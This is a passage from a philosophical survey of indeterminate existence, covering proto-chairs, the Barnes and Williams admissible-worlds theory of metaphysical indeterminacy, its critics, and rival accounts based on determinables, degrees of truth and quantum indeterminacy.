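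Carmichael puts the cut-off at the outer edge of the borderline region. Let D be "definitely", and let A be the claim that the pieces compose nothing. A is super-definite when it is definitely true, definitely definitely true, and so on without end:

D\*A ↔ DA ∧ DDA ∧ DDDA ∧ …

If D\*A holds, every claim in this list is definitely true, because that follows from the next one. When every member of a conjunction is true on every precisification, so is the whole conjunction. So whatever is super-definite is definitely super-definite (D\*A implies DD\*A). Carmichael concludes that the line between super-definite cases and all others is sharp. He holds that the proto-chair begins to exist at the first stage where it is no longer super-definite that the pieces compose nothing.

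He argues that everyone who explains vagueness by precisifications is already committed to such a line, for "red" and "bald" as much as for "compose". We feel sure that no sharp line separates red from not red, but few people have any feeling about whether one separates what is definitely definitely definitely definitely red from what isn't.

This answers the objection that a sharp line is counterintuitive, but not Sider's other objection, that nothing would explain the extra object on one side of the line. If precisifications are sharpened meanings, where the line for "compose" falls depends on how people use the word. If they had used it a little more strictly, the line would have fallen at a different stage. But surely that change in usage would not have changed the stage at which the proto-chair began to exist. So it is a remarkable coincidence that the proto-chair actually begins to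 exist exactly where our usage puts the line.

Carmichael considers a critic who thinks the proto-chair exists because the pieces stand in a further relation to it, "shmomposition". He answers that we can define this relation without adding a new basic one, by saying that the pieces shmompose something unless they super-definitely fail to compose it. However, if definiteness is partly a matter of what words mean, this definition explains the existence of a wooden object partly by facts about language. Someone who locates the source of vagueness in the world avoids this difficulty, but then has less reason to insist that every vague sentence contains a vague word, the claim that motivated proto-chairs in the first place.

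One can avoid a first stage by supposing that the additional object existed all along. Korman reports that Raul Saucedo believes an object fills the region of the head and handle even before assembly begins. Other philosophers identify material objects with the regions they occupy, and the region that the head and handle jointly occupy exists however far apart they are. But then it is hard to see why an object wouldn't also fill the joint region of your nose and the Eiffel Tower. Universalism seemed incredible because it added such objects, and these views add them too, even if they leave open whether the objects have parts.

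### Events, holes and words

Views that appeal to proto-chairs, future hammers or borderline concrete things all hold that something definitely exists, and that only its status as a present, concrete, composite object is unsettled. Kovacs (2022), in *Against the Status Response to the Argument from Vagueness*, groups these views as the "Status Response". He objects that even if they work for material objects, they fail for events, holes, shadows and created abstract things, because it can also be indeterminate how many of these there are.

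A cloud might thin out until it is borderline whether its water molecules still compose a cloud, and then condense again. If it is unsettled whether there was an event of the cloud dispersing, a defender of the Status Response needs an event that definitely happened and is a borderline dispersal. The molecules definitely moved further apart, but Kovacs finds it implausible that this movement and the borderline dispersal are the same event. He also discusses Jaegwon Kim's theory, on which there is an event exactly when something has a suitable property at a time. On this theory, if it is unsettled whether the thing has the property, it is unsettled whether there is an event, and there is no wider category of event-like things to which a definite "proto-event" could belong.

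The proto-chair itself raises the problem on such a theory. Suppose being a chair is a suitable property. It is vague whether the proto-chair is a chair, so it is vague whether there is an event or state of affairs of its being a chair. The proto-chair therefore makes the number of material objects definite, but not the number of events or states of affairs.

Words make the problem especially clear if, as some philosophers think, they are abstract things that people create by using them. Kovacs discusses "irregardless" as a borderline case. If it definitely exists, it seems to be the same sort of thing as "regardless", since speakers created it, use it to communicate and believe that it has a meaning. There is no evident way it could exist but be only a borderline word. It can't be borderline concrete either, because even clear examples of words are not concrete. Kovacs notes that musical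 works raise the same problem, as Friedell argued.

How widely this applies depends on one's view of events, holes and words. David and Stephanie Lewis identified a hole with the material that lines it. When someone slowly presses a thumb into clay, that material definitely exists, and the only question may be whether it yet counts as a hole-lining. Kovacs concedes that his objection is less clear on this view. Someone who holds that words are eternal patterns of sound or shape can say that "irregardless" always existed and that people gradually started using it. One can also hold that there is an event for every precise property that anything has at any time, and that nobody has chosen which of these events "the dispersal" names. But universalists treat the chair in the same way, so anyone who accepts so many events needs a reason to reject a similar profusion of material objects.

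The simplest option is to deny that there are any events, holes or words, but Kovacs observes that so sparse a view fits poorly with a belief in proto-objects or merely possible hammers. He charges that the Status Response is ad hoc. This charge gives no direct reason to think that there are no proto-chairs, but it makes them much less appealing. Someone who has to accept indeterminate existence for words might as well accept it for chairs too, and do without proto-chairs.

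Universalists face a version of the same problem, because their view settles how many material objects there are but not when a new word comes into existence. They too must either posit more created things, deny that there are any, or accept that it can be indeterminate whether one exists.

### Which cases still need indeterminate existence?

We can describe loose whiskers and loose table parts without indeterminate existence. We can also describe the half-built chair without it if we accept a proto-chair with an exact first moment. But the half-built chair remains a case of indeterminate existence for anyone who believes in chairs, thinks that composition depends on how well the pieces hold together, and rejects any sharp line at which a further object appears.

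The first and last moments of an organism do too, on van Inwagen's view. He could posit a proto-organism that definitely exists before it is settled whether there is a life. But the proto-organism would also begin at an exact moment, and he accepts indeterminate existence partly to avoid exact beginnings. For anyone who thinks that people create words, a word just coming into use is a stronger case, because there is no obvious candidate for a "proto-word".

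## How does the Barnes and Williams theory of metaphysical indeterminacy work?

Van Inwagen called indeterminate existence a mystery and gave up the law of excluded middle to allow for it. Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, propose a general theory that keeps classical logic. It covers any subject on which the world might be unsettled, such as the future, quantum physics or when things compose something. They ask what metaphysical indeterminacy is and how to reason about it. They answer the first question very briefly because they think nothing more basic explains it.

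### Unsettledness as a basic fact

Semantic theories such as Kit Fine's explain indefiniteness by what our words mean, and epistemic theories such as Timothy Williamson's explain it by what we cannot know. Ken Akiba, who believes in metaphysical indeterminacy, offered a third explanation of this sort. He proposed that reality extends along a "precisificational" dimension as well as through space and time, and that a claim is indeterminate when it holds at some points along this dimension but not at others.

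Barnes and Williams think that metaphysical indeterminacy, if there is any, is a basic feature of reality, as some philosophers think possibility or tense is. They deny that we can explain indeterminacy in general by facts that don't involve it. But one unsettled question can still depend on another. For example, it may be indeterminate whether two blocks compose something because it is indeterminate whether they touch.

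But if nothing explains the notion, someone may doubt that there is anything to understand. Barnes and Williams reply with a biconditional: it is metaphysically indeterminate whether p if and only if it is indefinite whether p and this indefiniteness comes from the world, not from how anyone represents it. They use the biconditional to identify the notion, not to say what metaphysical indeterminacy consists in, much as the phrase "the colour of ripe tomatoes" can teach someone which colour "red" stands for without explaining what red is.

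The biconditional helps only those who already understand "indefinite" without building a theory of its source into the word. Barnes and Williams think everyone understands it this way. Even young children, who have no views about semantics, can with a little help pick out cases where it is indefinite whether someone is bald. Barnes and Williams like the suggestion that indefiniteness is whatever plays a certain role in our thinking, for example by prompting hedged answers. Unfinished rules for using a word could play that role in some cases, the world could in others, and some cases could involve both.

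### The test for a worldly source

Talk of where indefiniteness "comes from" is rather loose, but Barnes proposed a test in her earlier paper *Ontic Vagueness: A Guide for the Perplexed*. If it might still be indefinite whether p even after we made the content of all our representations completely precise, and this isn't mere ignorance, then the world is at least part of the source.

John's height does not pass the test, because nothing about it remains unsettled once we fix what "tall" means. He is about 181.6 cm tall, so he is tall if "tall" means *at least 180 cm tall* and not tall if it means *at least 182 cm tall*.

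In van Inwagen's example of two blocks drifting together, we can make "larger" and "contact" as precise as we like. If there is an exact distance at which blocks begin to compose something, then it is settled at every moment whether anything larger than either block exists, even if we can't find out. But if composition depends on contact and no exact distance is the one that matters, then for a while it is indefinite whether anything larger exists, even with those words made precise, and this indefiniteness passes the test. Universalists and nihilists will reply that it was never indefinite. So the test can't establish that there is any metaphysical indeterminacy, but it does show what someone has to believe about the blocks to find it there.

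### Two options and no third

Barnes and Williams illustrate their view with Fred, a foetus at an intermediate stage of development. Suppose it is metaphysically indeterminate whether Fred has the cognitive capacities that would make him a person. On their view, there are only two possibilities, that Fred is a person and that he is not, and it is unsettled which obtains. They reject the idea that he is in a third condition between the two. Barnes, following Crispin Wright, argues that a third condition would lose the idea of unsettledness, because the world would then be settled in that condition.

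Barnes and Williams disagree here with van Inwagen, whose value ½ marks a condition that excludes both determinate truth and determinate falsity and affects how sentences combine. But their view of what indeterminacy is doesn't by itself give us classical logic. Eklund points out in *Being Metaphysically Unsettled* (2011) that one could accept that there are only two possible states of affairs and say that neither obtains when it is indeterminate whether p. Barnes and Williams agree that their view leaves the logic of indeterminacy open. Someone could combine it with a logic that rejects excluded middle, such as Hartry Field's. Barnes and Williams add a classical logic, built from possible worlds, as a separate part of the theory.

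### Admissible worlds

For Barnes and Williams, a possible world is an abstract object that represents a complete and consistent way for everything to be. For every claim p, either p is true in the world or not-p is. The actualized world is the one that represents everything as it really is. It is a representation of the concrete universe we live in, not the universe itself.

If everything is settled, then only one world is a candidate for being the actualized one. If it is unsettled whether Fred is a person, there are at least two candidates, one in which he is a person and another in which he isn't. Neither is determinately right and neither is determinately wrong. The candidates are the worlds that do not determinately misrepresent reality, and we can call them admissible:

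- A world is admissible if and only if nothing true in it is determinately false.
- It is determinate that p if and only if p is true in every admissible world.
- It is indeterminate whether p if and only if p is true in some admissible worlds and false in others.

Two independent unsettled questions would give four admissible worlds, but connected questions give fewer. Suppose it is determinate that blocks compose something exactly when they touch. If it is indeterminate whether two blocks touch, there are only two admissible worlds, one in which the blocks touch and compose something and one in which they do neither.

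Barnes and Williams acknowledge that this account would be circular as an analysis of "determinately", because the definition of an admissible world uses that word. They want to show people how to work with the notion, and the worlds turn questions about indeterminacy into more familiar questions about what is true in which world. One could even treat the worlds as a useful fiction.

It is determinate that exactly one world is actualized, even when several worlds are admissible, because each world represents itself as the actualized one. Suppose there are two admissible worlds, u and v. In u, it is true that only u is actualized, and in v, it is true that only v is. So "exactly one world is actualized" is true in both, and is therefore determinate, while "u is actualized" is true in only one of them, and is therefore indeterminate. Likewise, it was determinate that the row of men contained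 a shortest tall man, although no man was determinately that man.

### Why classical logic survives

Excluded middle holds because every admissible world is complete. Fred is a person in some of these worlds and not in others, but in each one he either is or isn't, so it is determinate that he either is or isn't a person.

Barnes and Williams take truth to be truth in the actualized world, so bivalence holds. "Fred is a person" is either true or false in whichever world is actualized. It is therefore determinate that the sentence is either true or false, but indeterminate which.

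Barnes and Williams could instead have defined truth as standard supervaluationism does. On that semantic theory, a sentence is true only if it is true on every sharpening of the language. This keeps excluded middle but gives up bivalence, because a sentence that is true on some sharpenings and false on others is neither true nor false. Williams defined truth in much the same way in his earlier work on metaphysical indeterminacy.

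Supervaluationism runs into trouble once we add "determinately" to the language. Writing D for "determinately", consider

p ∧ ¬Dp

or "p, but not determinately p". If truth is truth on every sharpening, this can never be true, because p would have to be true on every sharpening and then it would be determinate that p. In classical logic, when an assumption can't be true we may infer its negation. Here the negation says that if p, then determinately p. By the same reasoning, if not-p, then determinately not-p. Excluded middle gives us p or not-p, so it would follow that either determinately p or determinately not-p, and nothing would be indeterminate. A supervaluationist therefore has to stop this inference and give up *reductio ad absurdum* as a general rule.

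Adding "possibly" makes things worse. Whenever it is indeterminate whether p, the supervaluationist accepts

(p ∧ ¬Dp) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬D¬p)

although neither side of the disjunction can be true. If whatever can't be true is impossible, then a disjunction is possible here though each side is impossible, which contradicts ordinary modal logic. Supervaluationists can avoid this by denying that inconsistent claims are always impossible, but that is another departure from a natural way of reasoning.

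On the Barnes and Williams theory, "p, but not determinately p" is true when p is true in the actualized world and false in some other admissible world. It is then indeterminate whether p. An argument is valid if it preserves truth in the actualized world of every model, and *reductio* remains valid on this definition. Barnes and Williams also prove that the usual principles of modal logic hold for both "necessarily" and "determinately".

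The theory has the awkward consequence that one of these two sentences is true: "Fred is a person and it is indeterminate whether he is" or "Fred is not a person and it is indeterminate whether he is". Neither can be determinately true, since it would then be both determinate and indeterminate whether he is a person. So nobody can assert either as settled. But Eklund still finds it hard to see how either could be true. If Fred is a person, then a world in which he isn't conflicts with how things are, so how could it be a way of making our world precise? Barnes and Williams can answer that a world is inadmissible only if it conflicts with how things determinately are. This answer is consistent, but anyone who shares Eklund's puzzlement will be just as puzzled by "how things determinately are".

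### Counting the blocks

Suppose the two blocks are simples, and we count only the blocks and anything they compose. At *t*, when the blocks are in borderline contact, there are two admissible worlds, one where they do not touch and there are two things, and one where they touch and there are three. The last column gives van Inwagen's values, using his rules for "there is" and the usual rules for "or" (the higher value) and "and" (the lower value).

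| Claim | World with two things | World with three things | Status by admissible worlds | Status by three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are exactly two things | true | false | indeterminate | ½ |
| There are exactly three things | false | true | indeterminate | ½ |
| There are exactly two or exactly three things | true | true | determinately true | ½ |
| There are at least two things | true | true | determinately true | 1 |
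| There are exactly two and exactly three things | false | false | determinately false | ½ |

The two theories agree about "exactly two", "exactly three" and "at least two", but disagree about "exactly two or exactly three". In van Inwagen's logic, the value of a disjunction depends only on the values of its parts. Both parts here have the value ½, so the fact that one of the two numbers must be right makes no difference. Yet "there are at least two and at most three things" has the value 1, because the blocks definitely exist and there would be no fourth thing even if they had a fusion. This is strange because the two sentences are equivalent in classical logic, but have different values in van Inwagen's.

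The last row is worse for the three values, because nobody looking at the blocks would hesitate to deny that there are both exactly two things and exactly three. Williams (2008), in *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, notes that logics of this kind give an explicit contradiction the same status as an ordinary borderline claim, which many people find repugnant. A defender can reply that contradictions at least never have the value 1. Williams also describes a case that fits van Inwagen's actual view of composition. If the world contains only *n* particles arranged as a virus, and a virus is a borderline case of a living thing, then it is indeterminate whether there are *n* things or *n* + 1.

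Eklund suggests that the choice between these logics may matter less than it seems. Someone could accept everything Barnes and Williams believe about the admissible worlds and still use a three-valued language, giving a simple claim the value 1 if it is true in all of them, 0 if it is true in none, and ½ otherwise. He wonders whether anything makes one language the right one for describing an indeterminate world. Barnes and Williams reply in *Response to Eklund* that which notion we call "truth" isn't just a matter of labels, because we aim at truth in belief, we can know only what is true, and valid arguments preserve truth. They also doubt that we can always translate from admissible worlds into three values without losing information. In the blocks example, once we replace the two worlds with the value ½ for each number, we can no longer tell that exactly one of the numbers is right.

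Their other reasons for using classical logic are more practical. It is simple, and many successful scientific theories rely on it. A classical theory also shows that nobody can refute metaphysical indeterminacy by appealing to classical logic alone.

### The half-built chair

The theory has a less comfortable consequence for gradual series. Suppose the chair is assembled in 100 stages. The pieces determinately compose nothing up to stage 40 and determinately compose something from stage 61 on, and the stages in between are borderline. Suppose also that once the pieces compose something, they continue to do so. The sixth thing then appears at stage 41 in one admissible world, at stage 42 in another, and so on up to stage 61, so there are 21 kinds of admissible world. Every admissible world has a first stage with six things, so it is determinate that there is such a stage, although no stage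 is determinately the first.

This cut-off would be in the world, unlike a cut-off for "tall", which would be in the word's meaning. On this theory it is determinately true, and therefore true, that some tiny change between two stages adds an object. Sider thought it incredible that a tiny movement of one particle could do this.

Barnes and Williams would reply that "there is a first stage with six things" doesn't mean "there is a stage that is determinately the first". This removes part of Sider's objection. He asked why the new object should appear at one stage and not at the next, and if no stage is determinately the first, there is no settled fact of this kind to explain. But the reply doesn't help someone who finds it incredible that there is any first stage at all. Markosian and Merricks also believe in a sharp line, but they hold that it is settled where the line falls.

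### Domains that differ from world to world

The table for the blocks goes beyond Barnes and Williams's semantics in one respect. For simplicity, their formal models have a single domain, a fixed collection of objects that "there is" ranges over in every world, though they mention that there are alternatives. With a single domain, every admissible world has the same number of things, so it can never be indeterminate whether there are two things or three.

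The fixed domain also makes the principle ∇∃xFx → ∃x∇Fx valid. If it is indeterminate whether there is an F, then some object in the domain is F in one admissible world, and nothing is F in another. Since both worlds contain the same objects, that object is a borderline F. Friedell's criterion for indeterminate existence was a violation of this principle, so the single-domain models contain no indeterminate existence.

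To allow indeterminate existence, the domains have to vary. In *Metaphysically indeterminate existence*, Barnes (2013) uses one domain containing only *a* and another containing *a* and *b*. She insists that we state the indeterminate existence of *b* *de dicto*, not *de re*.

Whether varying domains block the *de re* claim depends on how we treat an object in worlds where it doesn't exist. Let *c* be the fusion of the blocks in the three-thing world. One rule is to check every admissible world. Then the three-thing world contains something whose existence is indeterminate, namely *c*, because *c* is missing from the two-thing world. The two-thing world contains no such thing, so it is indeterminate whether there is something whose existence is indeterminate. This agrees with what van Inwagen said about borderline existents at *t*.

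The other rule is to check only the admissible worlds in which the object exists. Then *c* exists in every world we check, and the *de re* claim is false in both the two-thing and the three-thing world. Nothing in either world is a borderline case of being larger than either block, since *c* is larger wherever it exists. On this rule the blocks are a determinate counterexample to the principle, as van Inwagen wanted. On the first rule, if we count *c* as not larger where it doesn't exist, the principle fails in only one of the two worlds.

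### Quantifying over objects and properties

Some philosophers define worldly vagueness *de re*. For Merricks, for example, it occurs when there is an object and a property such that no determinate fact settles whether the object has the property. Barnes and Williams do not adopt this definition, but they discuss how to express it in their framework.

Barnes and Williams use the example of Sparky, a particle that is charged in one admissible world and not in another. "There is something such that it is indeterminate whether it is charged" correctly comes out true. Suppose we also want to quantify over properties and say that there is an object x and a property X such that it is indeterminate whether x has X. If a property is just a set of objects, this can never be true, because whether Sparky belongs to a given set doesn't depend on which world is actualized. Treating properties as sets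 also makes it impossible for anything to have a property contingently, so the problem is with that treatment.

We could instead take a property to be a rule that assigns a set of objects to each world. But then any indeterminacy about one object makes it indeterminate what properties every other object has. If the location of a particle in a distant galaxy is indeterminate, it is indeterminate whether you have the property of being such that the particle is in a certain place. Barnes and Williams suggest restricting the claim to natural properties like charge. The restriction matters for the blocks, because in one world each block has the property of being such that there are exactly three things, and in the other world it lacks that property. This indeterminacy concerns how many things there are, and it would be misleading to treat it as a fact about either block's nature.

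### Necessary truths

Composition is plausibly not a matter of chance, so if blocks arranged in exactly this way compose something, then perhaps any blocks arranged in exactly this way must. In that case, at most one of the two worlds at *t* is possible, and one might object that an impossible world cannot be admissible.

Barnes and Williams have an answer, though they develop it for a mathematical example. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory don't settle. It may be indeterminate whether the hypothesis is true, but if it is true, it is necessarily true, and if false, necessarily false. To allow for this, they make all possibilities precise together. Each possible situation has its own set of admissible worlds, and a selection function picks one world from each set. If the function picks a world for our situation where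 the continuum hypothesis is true, it also picks such a world for every other situation.

We can treat composition in the same way. One selection function gives a fusion to all blocks arranged like these, in every possible situation, and another gives a fusion to none of them. Whether the blocks have a fusion is then indeterminate but not contingent. A necessary truth therefore need not be determinately true, and someone can believe that the correct answer to van Inwagen's special composition question is necessary and still think it leaves some cases unsettled.

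### Borderline cases of borderline cases

Suppose it is indeterminate whether Sparky is part of you. Classical logic also implies that either Sparky is determinately part of you, Sparky is determinately not part of you, or it is indeterminate whether Sparky is part of you. This may seem to replace two sharp categories with three.

One response applies what Barnes and Williams say about Fred. One of the three options can hold without it being determinate which one does. It could be indeterminate whether Sparky is a borderline part, which is higher-order indeterminacy. The simplest version of the model does not allow this, because all the admissible worlds have the same set of admissible worlds. If p is true in some of them and false in others, then it is indeterminate in each of them whether p, so it is determinately indeterminate whether p. To allow higher-order indeterminacy, different worlds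 must have different sets of admissible worlds.

For example, suppose p is true in worlds 1 and 2 and false in world 3. From the standpoint of world 1, only worlds 1 and 2 are admissible, while from the standpoint of world 2 all three are. Then in world 1 it is determinate that p, but in world 2 it is not. Since worlds 1 and 2 are both admissible from world 1, it is indeterminate in world 1 whether it is determinate that p.

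The other response is to deny that the question makes sense. On this view, there are only two ways things could be and it is unsettled which way they are, so "indeterminate" does not name a status that Sparky could have determinately or indeterminately. One of the two authors is attracted to this view. On its strictest version, we cannot apply "determinately" to a sentence that already contains it, or combine it freely with "possibly" or "there is". This is a serious drawback, because we could no longer ask whether you, whose parts are in fact determinate, might have had indeterminate parts. A milder version lets us repeat the word but takes "determinately determinately" to mean no more than "determinately".

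### Does metaphysical indeterminacy make sense?

Eklund agrees with Barnes and Williams that metaphysical indeterminacy makes sense, but he thinks they defend it badly. He imagines a philosopher who believes that the world is metaphysically ambiguous. Asked what this could mean, the philosopher answers that we know what ambiguity is and what it is for something to have its source in the world, so we should understand the combination. This wouldn't convince anyone, and the biconditional seems to rely on the same kind of answer. The philosopher can even adapt Barnes's test by defining metaphysical ambiguity as the ambiguity that would remain if we removed all ambiguity from our words.

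Barnes and Williams might say that "indefinite" already covers both semantic and epistemic cases, whereas "ambiguous" covers only semantic ones. Eklund is not sure that "indefinite" covers both. On the epistemic view there is always a fact of the matter, so one may think epistemic cases are not real indeterminacy. The uncontroversial cases would then all be semantic, as they are with ambiguity.

In their response, Barnes and Williams say that their argument does not depend on counting the kinds of indeterminacy. Even if all indeterminacy turned out to be semantic, we would still have a general concept of it, unless being semantic were part of what the word means. Being semantic is plausibly part of what "ambiguous" means, but not part of what "indeterminate" means. They also concede that Barnes's test isn't enough to make sense of anything. She meant it only to pick out the right cases, in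 terms a sceptic could accept.

This seems a good reply for indeterminacy in general. Someone who wonders whether the future is unsettled does not seem to be misusing a word about language. Eklund himself thinks we should have no trouble understanding hypotheses about an unsettled future and quantum physics.

Eklund's more serious doubt is about vagueness, by which he means the phenomenon behind puzzles about gradual series. Indeterminacy need not involve such a series, and it doesn't if it is now indeterminate whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. He points to a tradition, going back to Bertrand Russell, that treats vagueness as a feature of representations, like ambiguity. People who share this view can understand an indeterminate future and still find metaphysical vagueness unintelligible. Eklund also thinks Lewis's remark about the outback was directed at vagueness and would be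 irrelevant as an objection to quantum indeterminacy.

Barnes and Williams reply that Lewis used "vagueness" and "indeterminacy" interchangeably elsewhere. They also describe an approach to vagueness on which one first gives a theory of borderline cases and then tries to explain the puzzles about series. If borderline cases are just cases of indeterminacy, someone who accepts metaphysical indeterminacy has little reason to find metaphysical vagueness unintelligible. They admit that other approaches start from the puzzles, and that on these, doubts about vagueness need not extend to indeterminacy.

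This dispute matters a great deal for composite objects. The chair and the beginnings and ends of lives are cases of vagueness in Eklund's sense, because the main reason to think they have borderline stages is that no small step seems to make the difference between existing and not existing. Examples about the future or from physics may show that the world could be unsettled, but not that it could be unsettled in this gradual way.

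*How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* (*Analysis*, 2015) also attacks the theory's claim to be about the world. It objects that the possible worlds in the theory are only sets of sentences, and that a semantic theorist could accept everything Barnes and Williams say about them. This is a fair warning about the formal model, since a semantic theorist can use much the same mathematics with sharpened meanings in place of worlds. But the theory is about the world because Barnes and Williams believe that it would be unsettled which world is actualized even if every word had a precise meaning, not because it uses possible worlds. Lewis would reject that belief, so there is a real disagreement, but it is about the basic notion of indeterminacy, which the model uses and does not explain.

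### Worldly vagueness without vague objects

Abasnezhad and Jenkins (2018), in *Metaphysical Vagueness Without Vague Objects*, accept that the theory gives a workable account of metaphysical vagueness. But they argue that it can't accommodate genuinely vague objects, and that it even gives grounds for rejecting them.

Kilimanjaro has pebbles half embedded in its slopes. In every world that the model counts as admissible, each pebble either is or isn't part of the mountain, and the mountain has an exact border. It is therefore determinate that Kilimanjaro has an exact border, and indeterminate only which border it has. If a vague object is one whose border is blurred, then it is determinate that there are no vague objects.

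However, *What is ontic vagueness?* (2024) notes that philosophers disagree about what a vague object is. Williams suggests that we might call Kilimanjaro a vague object simply because it is metaphysically indeterminate what its parts are or where it is. The theory allows for vague objects in this weaker sense. He also sees no need to trace every case of indeterminacy to a vague object or a vague property. Similarly, it is contingent that he is sitting, but nobody thinks this contingency must come from either him or the property of sitting.

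The objection doesn't undermine the indeterminate existence of the blocks' fusion. Each block has an exact size in both admissible worlds, and in the world where they have a fusion, it has exactly two proper parts. Neither world contains anything imprecise, yet it is indeterminate whether there are two things or three. Since van Inwagen also denied that there could definitely be any borderline existents, his case for indeterminate existence did not depend on vague objects in the stronger sense.

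The objection does matter for one of his reasons for accepting indeterminate existence: living things seem to have no exact beginning or end. On the Barnes and Williams theory, it is determinate that Matthew the monkey began to exist at some exact point, but indeterminate which point. The theory therefore avoids van Inwagen's complaint about theories on which it is determinate, for every moment, whether a thing exists at that moment. But it won't fully satisfy someone who thinks that Matthew's life had no exact beginning at all.

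## Which other theories of worldly indeterminacy allow indeterminate existence?

For Barnes and Williams, indeterminacy means that it is unsettled which complete world is actualized. In each of those worlds, Kilimanjaro has an exact border and the half-built chair has an exact first stage. Other theories place the indeterminacy in objects themselves, in degrees of truth or in an extra dimension of reality. Their standard examples are mountains and particles, whose existence is not in question. The half-built chair is a harder test because a theory must describe the case without assuming that the chair exists.

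### Objects without exact properties

Jessica Wilson's theory relies on the relation between general properties, or determinables, such as red, and their specific versions, or determinates, such as scarlet. Normally a red thing has exactly one precise shade of red. Wilson suggests in *Indeterminacy in the World* that metaphysical indeterminacy occurs when something has a determinable but either no determinate of it (the "gappy" version) or more than one (the "glutty" version). Mount Everest, for example, has a boundary but may have no exact boundary.

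Suppose a table weighs ten kilograms with its loose piece and nine without it. Barnes and Williams would say it is determinate that the table weighs exactly nine or exactly ten, but indeterminate which. Wilson can say that the table has a weight but no exact weight, so it is false that it weighs exactly nine kilograms and false that it weighs exactly ten. This view needs no special logic, and it allows the blurred objects that the Barnes and Williams theory seemed to exclude.

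If the thing that the half-built chair's pieces compose has the determinable, then that thing exists, because nothing can have even a general property without existing. There are then six things, and nothing about existence is unsettled.

It doesn't help to ascribe the determinable to the pieces instead. On this proposal, the pieces have a general property with two specific versions, composing something and composing nothing, but they have neither version. A red thing can be neither scarlet nor crimson, but pieces that don't compose something thereby compose nothing. It would therefore be a contradiction for the pieces to have neither version, or to have both. Nor does it help to ascribe the determinable to the world as a whole and say that it contains some number of things but no exact number. If there are at least five things and at most six, "exactly five" and "exactly six" can't both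 be false.

So Wilson's account fits best with a view like Carmichael's, on which a proto-chair definitely exists and only its parts are unsettled. The account could be extended by letting determinates come in degrees. *Non-Accessible Mass and the Ontology of GRW* (2020) describes a version on which a particle has the property "up" to one degree and "down" to another, with the two degrees adding up to 1. The pieces might likewise compose something to degree 0.6 and nothing to degree 0.4. But then the degrees would explain the indeterminacy, and another theory starts from degrees.

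### Degrees of existence

Nicholas Smith defended indeterminate existence in *A Plea for Things That Are Not Quite All There* (2005). He accepts that vague composition entails vague existence, and holds that both are possible. In his later book on vagueness, he argues that any adequate account of vagueness needs degrees of truth, so that some sentences are truer than false ones but less true than true ones.

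Suppose the two blocks are in contact to degree 0.6 and their fusion therefore exists to degree 0.6. If it existed, it would definitely be larger than either block. A natural way to evaluate "there is an F" is to take, for each object, the lower of the degree to which it exists and the degree to which it is F, and then take the highest result. "There is something larger than either block" is then true to degree 0.6, although nothing is a borderline case of being larger. This is van Inwagen's counterexample with many values instead of three.

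Degrees of truth are attractive mainly because of how they treat gradual series. *Nicholas JJ Smith* (Williams 2011), a review of the book, summarizes its definition of vagueness. On this definition, "bald" is vague because, whenever two people are very similar in how much hair they have and how it is distributed, the claims that each is bald are very similar in respect of truth.

In the chair series, the borderline region lies between stage 40, where the pieces determinately compose nothing, and stage 61, where they determinately compose something. If the degree to which they compose something rises evenly, each of the 21 steps adds a little less than 0.05. There is still a last stage with the value 0, but no single step takes us from five things to six. So Smith, unlike Barnes and Williams, doesn't have to accept that some tiny step adds a whole object. His theory also fits the view that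 a monkey's life has no exact beginning.

However, the usual rules for combining degrees have the same drawback as van Inwagen's three values. "There are exactly two things" has the value 0.4 and "there are exactly three things" has the value 0.6, so the claim that there are both exactly two and exactly three things has the value 0.4, even though a contradiction shouldn't be nearly half true.

Eklund raises a different problem in *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy*. He defines a predicate "tall\*" that is completely true of men of 190 cm or more, completely false of men of 180 cm or less, and true to an exact intermediate degree of everyone in between. If degrees of truth make sense, we can presumably define such a word, but it doesn't seem vague. Nobody could use it to build a puzzle about a gradual series, because the definition fixes exactly how true it is at each height.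 Degrees of truth alone therefore don't amount to vagueness. Eklund adds that they may not amount to indeterminacy either, if indeterminacy means that it is unsettled whether something is true or false. If it is a settled fact that the chair exists to degree 0.6, then the question of whether it exists has a settled, though unusual, answer. Someone who finds partial existence intelligible may not mind this, but Barnes and Williams would say that it is not what they meant by indeterminacy.

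### An extra dimension

Akiba held that reality extends along a precisificational dimension as well as through space and time. Tibbles the cat has a particular whisker at some points on this dimension and lacks it at others, just as a cat can have a whisker on Monday and lack it on Tuesday. Everything is precise at each point, so ordinary logic holds there.

A thing can also be absent from some points, as Napoleon is absent from the present. The fusion of the two blocks is present at the points where they touch and absent from the others. This looks like indeterminate existence, but the comparison with time gives a reason to doubt that it is. People who think of time as a dimension like space usually hold that Napoleon exists and is merely located elsewhere in time. Likewise, if all the points on Akiba's dimension are equally parts of reality, the fusion exists and is merely located at some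 points and not others. Reality as a whole then contains three things, and that number is settled. We could avoid this conclusion by saying that only one point is real and that it is unsettled which, but that would be very close to the view of Barnes and Williams.

The number of things can also vary from point to point in another way. Akiba (2014), in *A defense of indeterminate distinctness*, holds that identical things are always determinately identical, but that distinct things need not be determinately distinct. When two roads share a stretch, someone standing on it sees one road, although there are two. Similarly, Tibbles and Tibbles minor, the cat without the whisker, may coincide at some points and differ at others. This may explain why it can seem unsettled how many cats are on the mat. It doesn't explain the case of the blocks, because at points where they don't touch, there is nothing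 larger than either block for their fusion to coincide with.

### The objection from quantum mechanics

Bradford Skow and George Darby argued in 2010 that quantum mechanics involves a kind of indeterminacy that complete worlds can't represent. Measuring an electron's spin in any direction always gives either up or down. On one common reading of the theory, an electron whose spin is definitely up in one direction has no definite spin in certain others. Barnes and Williams would naturally say that its spin in one of those other directions is up in some admissible worlds and down in others.

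The difficulty is that everything is settled in each of their worlds, including the value of every measurable quantity. According to *A variant of the Kochen-Specker theorem localising value indefiniteness* (2015), the Kochen-Specker theorem shows that the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics makes it impossible to consistently assign definite classical values to all such quantities. If every admissible world must respect this structure, there are no admissible worlds. Darby, Pickup and Robson, in *Deep Indeterminacy in Physics and Fiction*, call this "deep" indeterminacy because it belongs to the structure of the theory.

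The objection is weaker than it first appears. The theorem derives a contradiction from three assumptions together, and does not show which one to reject. Darby and colleagues point out that the objection also depends on further assumptions about how to interpret the mathematics, and that these must hold in every admissible world. They treat the objection as a reason to develop a more flexible theory, not as a proof that deep indeterminacy is possible.

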